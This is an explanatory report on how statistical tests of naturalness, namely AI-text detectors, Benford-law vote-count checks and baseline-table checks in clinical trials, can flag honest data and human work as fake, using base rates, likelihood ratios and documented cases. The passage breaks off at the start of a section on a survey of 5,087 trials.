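# When statistical tests of naturalness flag honest data and human work as fake

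## What a test of naturalness assumes

In the fall of 2024, a history professor at Adelphi University in New York accused a first-year student, Orion Newby, of handing in an AI-written essay because Turnitin's AI detector had reportedly given it a score of 100 percent. Newby said the work was his own. In January 2026, a judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason", Newsday reported, and ordered the school to expunge his record.

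Turnitin's detector belongs to a large family of statistical tools for catching fraud or machine-made content. Election analysts use such tools on vote counts, and research-integrity investigators use them on the tables of clinical trials. Teachers, publishers and online platforms use them on essays, manuscripts, photographs, voice recordings and user accounts. Each tool examines a finished item rather than how it was made. It compares the item with a statistical picture of what honest or human items look like, and flags the item if it departs from that picture or falls on the wrong side of it. This report calls such a tool a *naturalness test* and the picture its *reference model*.

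Running a test of naturalness takes three steps. The designer picks a reference model, a program scores how badly each item fits that model, and someone sets a *threshold* above which the test flags an item. Errors usually come from the choice of reference model or the threshold, and seldom from the arithmetic. An honest item may come from a process that the model doesn't describe, and a threshold that suits one collection of items may be far too low for another.

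### Laws, language models and learned boundaries

A statistician can state some reference models before seeing any data. If a clinical trial really assigned its patients to treatments at random, probability theory determines how often the groups should differ by a given amount in average age or weight before treatment begins. Benford's law gives the expected frequency of each leading digit in many lists of numbers, and analysts have applied it to vote counts.

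Text detectors often rely on a language model instead. The model assigns a probability to each next word given the words before it, so a program can use it to measure how predictable an essay's wording is. The designers assume that people write less predictably than machines do, so an essay looks suspicious if its wording is too predictable. The detectors that misjudged essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English exam, worked largely on this principle, and so did some of the detectors that researchers ran on academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT.

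In the remaining type of test, nobody writes down the reference model. Engineers collect examples labeled human or generated and fit a classifier that draws a boundary between them. "Human" then means "on the same side as the human examples in the training set". Current commercial text detectors work this way, including those that researchers tried on old admissions essays and old web pages. So do most detectors of generated photographs, synthetic voices and automated social-media accounts. Autistic writers who report false accusations, including Newby, faced whichever product their accusers used.

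### What a bad fit establishes

When the reference model is a stated law, the score is usually a p-value. The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.001 means that data obeying the model would give a result at least this extreme about once in a thousand tries.

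*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value tests every assumption in the model at once, so a very small one does not reveal which assumption is false. A p-value of 0.001 therefore does not mean there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the data are honest. A fraud test always assumes at least that nobody tampered with the data and that untampered data would follow the reference model. If the second assumption is false, honest data can repeatedly produce tiny p-values. Physics World has described how this happens when analysts compare the first digits of honest American vote counts with Benford's law, because of precinct size and two-party competition.

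In 1988 prosecutors in Maryland tried Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse, for killing patients with potassium chloride. By their evidence, 57 cardiac arrests had happened while she was the primary nurse, and no other nurse had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of so many happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her, holding that the state had at most placed her at the scene. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, uses the case to separate two questions that the testimony conflated. The tiny probability is evidence against pure chance at a constant risk, but not against every innocent explanation, since something unmeasured about the ward or the patients could also have raised the death rate.

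Green and colleagues add that murder by a nurse is also extremely rare, so the court has to weigh two unlikely explanations against each other. They compare this to the case of a California couple who won two lotteries on the same day, which one estimate put at odds of one in 26 trillion. Nobody seriously claimed that this proved the lotteries were rigged. A rigged draw was also unlikely, and with millions of people playing, somebody was bound to be extraordinarily lucky.

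The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a test result if the item is fake, divided by the probability of the same result if the item is honest and comes from this particular source. Suppose 80 percent of fakes reach a certain score, but data that follow the reference model reach it only once in a million times. If the honest source follows that model, the ratio is 800,000, and the evidence of fakery looks overwhelming. But if the source doesn't follow the model and reaches the same score 40 percent of the time, the ratio is only 2, which is weak evidence, even though the p-value is still one in a million.

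For text, Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows that this ratio is the ideal score: a detector that knew exactly how probable each possible text was under the human source and under the AI source could do no better than compare the two. Even that detector would make mistakes. Schnell measures the separation between the sources by their total variation distance, written TV, which is 0 if they produce every text with equal probability and 1 if no text could come from both. When the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

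½ × (1 − TV).

With a distance of 0.8, for instance, even the best possible detector is wrong 10 percent of the time. More text may help because it supplies more evidence, but a better algorithm can only approach this limit.

The calculation also assumes that all human writing comes from a single source, and Schnell argues that no such source exists. A mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist working in a second language write from different distributions, so the same sentence has a different likelihood ratio for each of them. This is the central weakness of a general-purpose naturalness test, and it applies equally to a trained classifier that produces no p-value. A high score from such a classifier places the item on the AI side of a boundary, but honest work that differs from the human examples in the training set may fall there too.

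### From error rates to wrong accusations

At a given threshold, a test's *false positive rate* is the share of honest or human items it flags, and its *sensitivity* is the share of fraudulent or AI-generated items it flags. In the notation of *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), the false positive rate is Pr[s ≥ τ | y = 0] and sensitivity is Pr[s ≥ τ | y = 1], where s is the score, τ is the threshold, and y is 1 for an AI-generated text and 0 for a human one. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so whoever sets it has to decide how many missed fakes to accept to avoid one false accusation.

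Jabarian and Imas propose making that decision openly. An institution first names the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5 percent, and then adjusts each detector's threshold until the detector meets that cap on texts like those the institution handles. Of the four detectors they compared this way, only the one from the company Pangram met the 0.5 percent cap without losing accuracy. The material used to set a threshold can greatly change the false positive rate. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) found that one detector of generated images flagged either 0.2 percent or 39.1 percent of the same real smartphone photographs, depending on which images were used to set its threshold.

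A teacher with a flagged essay wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. That depends on the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, and also on the *base rate*, the share of all tested items that really are fake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent, so it flags 90 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 9 of its 99 flags, or about 9 percent, are wrong. If the false positive rate is 10 percent, it flags 90 human essays, and half of its flags are wrong. The first two rows below show these results, and the other two repeat the calculation for a class in which half the essays are AI-written.

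| AI-written essays among 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 5 | 1% |
| 500 | 10% | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers more quickly. For a bare flag, it is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 in the first row and 9 in the second. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. With 100 AI-written essays and 900 human ones, the odds that an essay is AI-written start at 1 to 9. A ratio of 90 raises them to 10 to 1, while a ratio of 9 raises them only to 1 to 1.

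Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, because real attacks make up so little of the traffic that false alarms easily outnumber correct ones. Schnell's figures show a similar problem for essays. If only 1 percent of essays are AI-generated and a detector has 95 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false positive rate, about 16 percent of the essays it flags are AI-generated.

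In detectors' defense, the bottom half of the table shows that most flags are correct where AI use is common, even with a mediocre test. But a teacher rarely knows the base rate in the class, and the detector's score does not measure it. As Schnell points out, "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model score or the share of sentences that look machine-made, not the probability that the essay is fake. The same doubt applies to Newby's 100 percent. The university's violation report did not explain how Turnitin's detector had arrived at it, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*.

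### Averages and the people inside them

A false positive rate is an average over some collection of honest items, and it can be low overall while being high for a small group. In the earlier example, a detector wrongly flags 9 of 900 human essays. Suppose 50 of those essays come from students whose writing it wrongly flags 10 percent of the time. They receive 5 of the wrong flags, and the other 850 essays receive 4, a rate of just under half a percent. The overall rate is still 1 percent, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it. Yet if AI use is equally common in both groups, half of the flags in the small group are wrong, compared with fewer than one in twenty among everyone else.

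Real false positive rates vary at least this much. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), written for Pangram, puts the company's average at roughly 1 in 10,000. The measured rates ranged from zero for political speeches to 0.23 percent for recipes, more than fifty times the 0.004 percent for academic essays. Emi attributes the higher rates to text that is short, formulaic and scarce in online training data. High rates do more harm when they fall on a group of people. In 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of a collection of TOEFL essays, which are written by non-native English speakers.

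Nobody can find such a gap from flags alone, because a flag on a student's essay does not show whether the student wrote it. Even Newby's victory does not give a statistician a confirmed false positive. He won in a type of proceeding where a New York court reviews whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, and the law firm LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) attributes the outcome to a lack of fair process. Measuring a false positive rate requires *control data*, items that the tester already knows to be honest or human.

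For text, researchers usually get samples they can presume are human by using writing from before AI tools were common. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 passages from before 2020. *Style as a Confound* (2026) uses academic writing from 2018 to 2022, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses applications that predate ChatGPT. The method also works on a small scale. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a university teacher describes running Pangram on 278 reading responses that students in the teacher's course had written before November 2022. Pangram rated all of them human. For that teacher, this is better evidence than any vendor's average because it comes from the same course and the same kind of assignment.

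Old texts can still mislead if they differ from new ones in some irrelevant way. Emi describes an early Pangram model that did very well on Wikipedia articles set aside for testing and badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The human articles in the company's dataset had oddly formatted pronunciation guides, and the model had learned to spot the formatting. Small samples also limit what a test can show. Zero flags among 278 responses is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an actual false positive rate of about 1 percent. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 human texts without a single flag, and that many may not exist for a small group of writers.

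## Benford's law and honest vote counts

Benford's law describes the first digits of the numbers in many large collections, such as town populations, river areas and company accounts. Under the law, a number starts with the digit d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, 30.1 percent of numbers begin with a 1, 17.6 percent with a 2 and 4.6 percent with a 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881 because the pages of logarithm tables for numbers with low first digits were more worn than the rest. The physicist Frank Benford documented it across many kinds of data in 1938. Auditors use the law to look for invented figures in accounts, and some election analysts have hoped to catch invented votes the same way.

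### Which numbers follow the law

A number starts with 1 if it lies between 1 and 2, between 10 and 20, between 100 and 200, and so on. On a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten has the same length, those stretches take up 30.1 percent of the line, since log₁₀ 2 is 0.301. The stretches for 9 take up 4.6 percent. When data spread smoothly over several factors of ten, each first digit appears about as often as its share of the line. *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) illustrates this with an investment of $100 that doubles every year. Its value spends 12 months between $100 and $200, about seven between $200 and $300, and less than two between $900 and $1,000.

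Real data can come very close to Benford's law. In *Benford's Law and County-Level Votes in US Presidential Elections*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, Brooks Groharing and David McCune look at the 2010 populations of Pennsylvania's 2,109 towns, which ranged from 10 to 1,526,006. Of these populations, 30.7 percent start with a 1 and 4.4 percent with a 9.

Data that span a wide range do not always fit Benford's law. Lottery tickets numbered from 1 to 999,999 cover six factors of ten, yet each first digit appears on exactly 111,111 of them. Mathematicians have no complete list of the conditions under which natural data must follow the law. *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law* (2020) cites an article by two specialists, Berger and Hill, subtitled "No simple explanation in sight for mathematical gem". *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*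 (2026) lists short data sets, artificially generated data and data with specific constraints as kinds that tend to deviate from the law. Precinct vote counts belong in the last group because the size of the precinct limits every count.

Suppose every precinct in a city has between 500 and 800 voters, and one candidate wins between 70 and 85 percent of the vote in each. The candidate's counts will run from 350 (70 percent of 500) to 680 (85 percent of 800), so they will all start with 3, 4, 5 or 6. Under Benford's law, 63 percent of the counts would start with some other digit. In a city with 1,000 such precincts, the expected number of counts starting with 1 is 301, but there would be none. The chi-squared test, the usual test of fit, adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the nine digits and rejects the law at the 5 percent level if the total is above 15.51. The missing 1s alone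 contribute 301 to that total.

If the opponent's support varies more, from 2 percent in some precincts to 30 percent in others, the opponent's counts run from 10 to 240. That range spans more than a factor of ten, so the counts come much closer to Benford's law. An analyst comparing the two candidates' charts would see one who seems to follow the law and one who breaks it, even though there was no fraud. If somebody then stuffed 50 extra ballots for the winner into every precinct, the winner's counts would run from 400 to 730 and fail the test just as badly. The winner's counts fail with or without the fraud, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is close to 1.

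### The second-digit test

In 2005, Henry Brady pointed out that in a close two-way race across districts of 100 to 1,000 voters, each candidate's most common first digit would be 4, 5 or 6. Walter Mebane, a political scientist and a leading advocate of digit tests for elections, accepted the point and turned to the second digit instead. Benford's law extends to it. The probability that the second digit is d is

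Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over k from 1 to 9,

where k stands for the possible first digits.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit (%) | – | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Second digit (%) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

Under Benford's law, second digits have a mean of 4.187, slightly below the 4.5 that ten equally common digits would give. An analyst can compare all ten frequencies with those the law predicts or check whether the mean differs from 4.187. Mebane (2006), in *Election Forensics*, applied the test to recent American presidential elections. Part of its appeal was that it needs only the vote counts, and Mebane suggested using it to flag suspicious data alongside observers and recounts.

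Testing the second digit avoids the worst of the precinct problem, because counts between 350 and 680 can't start with 1 but can have any second digit. In a range that narrow, though, the ten second digits are almost equally common, so their mean is near 4.5. With 1,000 precincts, a mean above about 4.42 differs significantly from Benford's law at the 1 percent level, so the clean city in the example would probably fail this test too.

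Tests on real elections gave mixed results. *Quick Anomaly Detection by the Newcomb–Benford Law* (2012) reported that American results from 2004 fit both the first-digit and second-digit frequencies very well. *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum* (2012) recounts that, among several elections in three countries, the second-digit test firmly rejected only the electronic NO votes in Venezuela's recall referendum. That rejection used counts for each voting notebook, the smaller reporting unit. In the counts for whole polling centers, all the voting options fit. Either the test missed fraud in the polling-center counts or it raised a false alarm in the notebook counts, and the digits alone are not enough to tell which.

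The 2009 German federal election is closer to a control case, because it had drawn no serious allegation of fraud. When Shikano and Mack ran the test on it, the test pointed to fraud in a number of constituencies. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* cites their work to show that accurate results can deviate widely from Benford's law. In the federal elections from 1990 to 2005, the second-digit test rejected 51 of 190 state-level sets of party-list votes.

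### Simulated and documented frauds

Deckert and colleagues tested how often the second-digit test was right by simulating elections in which they controlled the fraud. Each election had 1,000 precincts. Voters held positions on two policy dimensions, and the 40 to 60 percent who turned out chose the nearer of two candidates. The winner took a little over half the vote in some runs and about two-thirds in others. To rig an election, the program moved between 0 and 30 percent of the loser's votes in each precinct to the winner, 15 percent on average. They flagged any candidate whose mean second digit differed significantly from 4.187 at the 1 percent level.

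In some runs, every precinct had the same number of eligible voters (1,000, 10,000 or 20,000). In others, precinct sizes varied but averaged one of those numbers, with small precincts more common than large ones. The table counts each candidate in each election separately. Its last row covers only the runs in which precinct sizes varied and averaged 1,000 voters.

| Precincts | Clean counts flagged | Rigged counts flagged | Likelihood ratio |
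|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 80 of 102 (78%) | 72 of 102 (71%) | 0.9 |
| Varied sizes | 57 of 170 (34%) | 68 of 170 (40%) | 1.2 |
| Varied sizes, average 1,000 | 26 of 70 (37%) | 31 of 70 (44%) | 1.2 |

With equal-sized precincts, the test flagged clean counts slightly more often than rigged ones. With varied precincts, it flagged a third of the clean counts and missed 60 percent of the rigged ones. Deckert and colleagues concluded that its success rate was "essentially equivalent to a toss of a coin". Their appendix shows that most of the mean digits from clean elections with equal-sized precincts lie between 4.3 and 4.8, around the 4.5 expected from evenly spread digits, which may explain why the test did so badly there.

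They also tried the test on elections where other evidence had established fraud. In November 2004, Ukraine's election commission declared Viktor Yanukovich the winner of a presidential runoff. An official in the president's administration testified that 1.1 million votes for Yanukovich had appeared in the commission's public count but had never registered on the president's computers. The Supreme Court ordered a new runoff in December, observers went in large numbers to the suspicious districts, and Viktor Yushchenko won. The two runoffs had the same candidates and the same voters, but the first involved massive fraud and the second little or none.

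Across Ukraine's 755 counties, Yushchenko's mean second digit was 4.21 in both the rigged November vote and the clean December one. Yanukovich's fell from 4.37 to 4.28, closer to the value Benford's law predicts. But the fraud had also added at least 1.5 million voters to turnout, and the mean for turnout was closer to the predicted value in the rigged vote, at 4.22, than in the clean one, at 4.39. With only 755 counts, a mean has to reach about 4.46 to be significant at the 1 percent level, so a careful analyst would have flagged neither election.

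The parliamentary election of 2007 gave a clearer test, because investigators had worked out how the fraud was done as well as how large it was. In about 350 of the 2,455 precincts in the Donetsk region, officials moved between 100,000 and 160,000 votes from the Party of Regions to the Socialists, who needed help to reach the 3 percent threshold for seats. The stolen votes made up as much as 80 percent of the Socialist total there but only 5 to 10 percent of the votes for Regions. Yet the Socialists' mean second digit was 4.08, close to the Benford value, while the mean for Regions was further from it, at 3.66.

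A footnote in the article attributes the low mean second digit for Regions to precinct size. In the 1,841 precincts where Regions won between 100 and 1,000 votes, its mean was 4.43. In the 530 precincts where it won more than 1,000, the mean was 1.00. Counts just over 1,000 have a second digit of 0, 1 or 2, even when the counting is honest.

For Russia's 2008 presidential election, Deckert and colleagues ranked the regions by how far the mean second digit of Dmitry Medvedev's precinct counts was from 4.187, the mean Benford's law predicts. They expected the ethnic republics to rank highest, since several had reported nearly universal turnout and support for him. Ingushetia ranked 8th, Chechnya 20th, Dagestan 47th and Bashkortostan 71st. The top six regions, including St. Petersburg, had given Medvedev slightly less than 70 percent of the vote on average, compared with 89.4 percent in the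 suspect republics.

### Mebane's reply

In *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, Mebane (2011) conceded Deckert and colleagues' central point that a mean second digit significantly different from 4.187 is not, on its own, evidence of fraud. But he thought their arguments for it were unsound.

Mebane argued that they were wrong to tie the test to Benford's law at all. A process that follows the law does so in every number base. Since the first digits of vote counts usually don't follow it, the law doesn't apply to vote counts, and any match in the second digit must come from something else, such as a mixture of statistical processes. He preferred the term "second-digit Benford-like tests". He acknowledged that this is a problem for his own method too. Without the law, there is no mathematical reason to expect a second-digit mean of 4.187, so the test needs a theory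 of elections instead.

Mebane also thought the simulation was irrelevant because its outcome was never in doubt. Its random components follow normal distributions, whose second digits generally don't match the Benford frequencies. Deckert and colleagues hadn't shown that their artificial electorate produced digits like those of any actual election. Mebane's earlier work had started from real Florida counts that did match the second-digit frequencies, then looked for simulated processes that could reproduce them. His objection is a good reason not to treat 34 percent as the false positive rate in real elections. The test is still hard to rely on, though, because an analyst examining a disputed election rarely knows whether an honest count there would have resembled Florida's or the simulation's.

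Mebane also objected to the level of aggregation. He wrote that precincts of 10,000 or 20,000 voters do not exist, and that the 2004 Ukrainian figures were for counties, while he had developed the test for precincts. This is correct, but dropping the oversized precincts barely changes the simulation results (last row of the table), and the Donetsk and Russian figures came from precincts.

Mebane questioned whether Russia's republics were the right benchmark. He and Kirill Kalinin had found too many precinct totals ending in 0 or 5, and suspicious peaks in turnout at exactly 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent. These patterns were perhaps stronger in the oblasts, or ordinary provinces, than in the republics. If so, a ranking with oblasts near the top may be less absurd than it looked. He and Kalinin had also used second-digit tests with other variables to separate fraud from strategy in the 2007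 and 2008 elections, though he described that analysis as preliminary and possibly wrong.

He proposed replacing the Benford value of 4.187 with an expected value that depends on the election. Voters sometimes act strategically, for instance by abandoning a candidate who can't win, and this changes the second digits of honest counts. In Los Angeles, his example, presidential votes deviated strongly from the Benford value in both 2000 and 2004, and he remarked that no reasonable person believed massive fraud had gone unnoticed there. An analyst should therefore work out what an honest election with the same candidates and voters would produce, and treat only departures from that as suspicious.

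This is sound advice for any naturalness test, but it removes most of the second-digit test's original appeal, which was that it needed only the counts. It also requires a model of voter behavior good enough to predict small shifts in digits. Mebane and Kent (2013), in *Second Digit Implications of Voters' Strategies and Mobilizations in the United States*, examined how strategy and mobilization affect the digits. Mebane later reviewed the simple version of the test using data from four countries, and wrote that the claim that deviations from Benford's law indicate election fraud "generally fails". *Sociophysics in the mexican case* (2014) quotes this review and discusses an earlier use of the test to allege fraud in Mexico's 2006 presidential election.

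### Last digits

Deckert and colleagues did cite one digit test as an example of better reasoning. Its inventors, Beber and Scacco (2012), examine the last digit of each vote count in *What the Numbers Say*. Whether a candidate gets 431 or 437 votes in a precinct is nearly a matter of chance, so in a clean election each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about 10 percent of the time. This holds for a very wide range of distributions and does not depend on Benford's law. It requires only that the counts aren't packed into a very narrow band (as a rule of thumb, their standard deviation should be at least 10) and that few of them have just one or two digits. The example city's counts, which range from 350 to 680, meet both conditions.

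The test also assumes that people are bad at inventing random digits. In an experiment that Beber and Scacco describe, 458 students were each asked to write down 25 random digits. About 70 percent of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row, but only 8 percent of truly random sequences of that length would have no such repeats. An official who makes up a whole results sheet has no reason to care about the last digits, and so may leave traces of the fabrication there.

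Beber and Scacco tried the test on four elections. In Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, which had raised no suspicions, the last digits from 5,976 wards were evenly spread. In the handwritten sheets they copied from the 2003 presidential election in Nigeria's Plateau state, far too many counts ended in 0. If the counts were clean, digits at least this uneven would appear about once in 100 times for the ruling party's votes, and less than once in 10,000 times for the main opposition party's votes, the registered voters and the total votes. Senegal's 2000 presidential election passed the test, with p-values of 0.45 and 0.80, but its disputed 2007 election failed, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.002.

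Extra zeros in vote counts may come from poll workers rounding numbers to make the arithmetic easier, without favoring anyone. Beber and Scacco answered that rounded totals would not match the sum of the party votes, and that wards with many such addition errors were generally not the wards with suspicious digits. They also argued that if West African officials habitually rounded, the 2000 election in Senegal should also have had extra zeros, and it did not.

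These are reasonable answers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Without the counts ending in 0, the Nigerian digits were not significantly uneven (p = 0.11). The experiments had suggested that cheats avoid repeating a digit, but the Nigerian sheets had, if anything, too many repeats. The classification of the Senegalese elections is uncertain, since regional observers called the 2007 vote "sufficiently free and transparent" despite isolated but serious incidents. Four elections are also too few to estimate a false positive rate.

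The test also misses stuffed ballot boxes and voter intimidation, as its inventors acknowledge, because it can detect only numbers that somebody made up by hand. In Donetsk, officials put real ballots in the wrong pile, and counting those piles would give ordinary last digits.

### The claims about the 2020 election

After the 2020 American presidential election, supporters of Donald Trump argued that Joe Biden's precinct counts in cities such as Chicago and Philadelphia broke Benford's law while Trump's followed it. On November 7 the website GNews published an item headlined "Joe Biden's votes violate Benford's Law (Mathematics)", which noted that analysts had used the law on Iran's 2009 election. Truth or Fiction's fact-check *Does Benford's Law Prove Election Fraud in Biden Votes?* reports that a verified Twitter user named Hoft shared the item and drew a large response.

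The Chicago argument fails for the reason shown in the worked example. Most of Biden's precinct counts in such a city have three digits, according to the Chance article, so they span too few factors of ten for the first-digit law to apply. Trump's better fit doesn't support the argument, because a candidate with low and uneven support can come closer to the law without any cheating.

Mebane, whose methods the claimants had borrowed, published a working paper on November 10 that applied the second-digit test and other statistical tools to precinct counts from Fulton County in Georgia, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, Milwaukee and Chicago. Physics World reported that he found no signs of irregularity in any of them. Mark Nigrini, an accounting professor who specializes in Benford's law, examined Milwaukee County precinct by precinct in *2020 Presidential Election Analysis of Milwaukee County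 Results Using Benford's Law* and reported no sign of intentional or unintentional errors.

Kossovsky and Miller's *Report on Benford's Law Analysis of 2020 Presidential Election Data* found no evidence of fraud either, using the ordinary test and a new one in base 3. In base 3 the first digit can only be 1 or 2, and Benford's law predicts 63.1 percent 1s and 36.9 percent 2s. Counts that span less than a factor of ten may still span more than a factor of three, so clustering distorts the base 3 test less. All these results rebut the claim that the digits pointed to fraud, but they are not strong evidence that the counts were clean, because the tests miss much of the fraud they look for.

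Some critics thought the fact-checkers demanded too much proof. Althouse (2020), in *To say "deviation from Benford's Law does not prove election fraud took place"...*, objected to a Reuters article that asked whether the digits gave clear proof of fraud. Evidence can be relevant without being proof, and courts routinely admit such evidence. But Biden's Chicago counts would have failed the first-digit test in an honest election and in a moderately rigged one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the failure barely changes the odds of fraud.

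A more careful version of the claim used vote totals from Pennsylvania's 67 counties, which do cover several factors of ten. In the Chance article, Groharing and McCune calculated a chi-squared value of 5.68 for Trump's totals and 16.69 for Biden's. The 5 percent cutoff is 15.51, so Biden's totals fail the test.

To find out what such a failure means, Groharing and McCune ran the same test on the seven presidential elections from 1996 to 2020. They tested the county totals for both major parties in every state with at least 40 counties, which gave 448 sets. If county votes followed Benford's law, about 22 of these sets would fail at the 5 percent level, but 64 failed, 36 Democratic and 28 Republican. The typical set also fit somewhat badly, with a median chi-squared value of 9.88, compared with about 7.3 for data that follow the law. Unless many of these elections were fraudulent, the test's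 false positive rate is well above the nominal 5 percent, because county votes only roughly follow Benford's law.

Biden's 16.69 is not unusual, since 52 of the 448 values were higher. The values for Republican totals in Iowa ranged from 27.36 to 42.95, probably because of where Republican voters live. Across 2016 and 2020, nine of Trump's values were above Biden's highest anywhere, 16.86. Some people had pointed instead to a jump in Biden's Pennsylvania chart, where 3.25 times as many county totals started with 4 as with 3. Groharing and McCune found jumps at least that large in 92 of the 448 sets. Their finding that 200 sets had at least one digit whose frequency was significantly off is less persuasive, because with nine digits to test, roughly a third of sets drawn from a perfect Benford distribution would also have one.

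Even an extreme test result would not have shown who was responsible. Trump alleged that officials had thrown out his ballots and that machines had switched his votes to Biden, and such fraud would distort Republican totals as well as Democratic ones. The article ends by inviting readers to run the second-digit test on Pennsylvania's counties, where Trump's totals fail "spectacularly" and Biden's pass.

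### Pairs of final digits

Interest in digit tests has outlasted the dispute. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, published a survey of such tools with recommendations for helping the public use them. A careful recent attempt to build a better one is *A Novel Benford-Based Approach for Detecting Statistical Anomalies in Precinct-Level Election Data*, by Eigen, Miller and Dayaratna. Steven Miller is the Williams College mathematician who worked on the base-3 analysis, and his coauthors are researchers at Advancing American Freedom, a policy organization in Washington. The paper counts how often the last two digits of a vote count match, as in 433 or 500. Ten of the 100 possible pairs match. Under Benford's law, the expected share of matches is 10.9 percent when these are the first and second digits, 10.03 percent when they are the second and third, and almost exactly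 10 percent for later pairs.

Beber and Scacco had already tested for repeated final digits. The new method adds a check on the reference model before the analyst uses it. For each candidate in each county, a program fits a discrete Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for skewed counts, to the precinct results. It tests whether the curve fits, draws artificial counts from it, and checks that these have matching final digits about 10 percent of the time. The method flags a county only if the curve fits and the artificial counts behave as expected but the real counts do not. It can therefore exclude an unusual set of precincts instead of treating it as suspicious, which the first-digit test could not do.

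Eigen and colleagues applied the method to nine states. It flagged 33 of 1,356 county-candidate combinations in 2016 and 17 of 1,326 in 2020. The researchers say a flag may justify a closer look but does not establish a mechanism, intent or wrongdoing, and they recommend using the method alongside other forensic tools.

Some of the flags may be artifacts of the chi-squared test, which is unreliable when expected numbers are small. The study kept counties with as few as five precincts, where the expected number of matches is only 0.5. Nebraska, where many counties have few voters, supplied 13 of the 33 flags in 2016. If three of five counts have matching final digits, the chi-squared value is 13.9, which gives a p-value of about 1 in 5,000. The exact probability of three or more matches is about 1 in 117. An exact test would avoid this problem.

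Large counties have the opposite problem. A clean county with 100 precincts should have about 10 matches. Even without correcting for testing many counties, the method flags a county at the 5 percent level only if it has four or fewer matches, or 16 or more. An official who invented the results of five precincts would be very unlikely to change the number of matches that much. Like the last-digit test, this one can't detect fraud that moves or adds real ballots before the count.

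The American results can't show how well the method separates fraud from honest counting, because nobody has an independent record of which of the 50 flagged cases, if any, involved tampering. Testing the method on elections with documented fraud would give a first estimate of its sensitivity. Eigen and colleagues suggest Ukraine's 2004 presidential election for such a test but leave it to future work.

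## Baseline tables in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a better reference model than election analysts, who don't know exactly how an honest candidate's votes should scatter across precincts. In a trial, random assignment determines how much the groups should differ before treatment. Trial reports usually include a *baseline table* showing each group's averages for characteristics such as age, weight and blood pressure. Anyone who invents a trial has to invent this table too, and may make the groups look similar without considering how similar chance would have made them.

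John Carlisle, an anesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, turned this into a naturalness test. In 2012 he reported that the baseline figures in trials by the anesthesia researcher Yoshitaka Fujii were very unlikely to have come from proper randomization. By 2017 Fujii had 183 retractions, the most of anyone on the list kept by Retraction Watch (2017).

### From a table to one p-value

Carlisle needs only the averages, standard deviations and group sizes in a trial report. For each continuous variable, such as age, he calculates a p-value for the difference between the groups' averages. The p-value is close to 1 if the averages are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. He calculates it in up to three ways and keeps the result closest to 0.5, which gives the trial some benefit of the doubt.

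Under honest randomization, each p-value should be *uniform*, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To judge the whole table, Carlisle converts each p-value into a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve, and combines the k scores by Stouffer's formula:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k.

If the scores are independent, Z also follows the standard normal curve, which gives one p-value for the trial. In *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (2017), the psychologist Nick Brown works through a table with p-values of 0.95, 0.84, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.92. The scores add up to 4.54, so Z is 2.03, and groups in an honest trial would be at least this alike about 2 percent of the time. With ten p-values that are similarly high overall, that falls to 0.2 percent. On Carlisle's scale, a combined p-value near 0 means that the groups are too alike,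 and one near 1 means that they are too different.

### The survey of 5,087 trials

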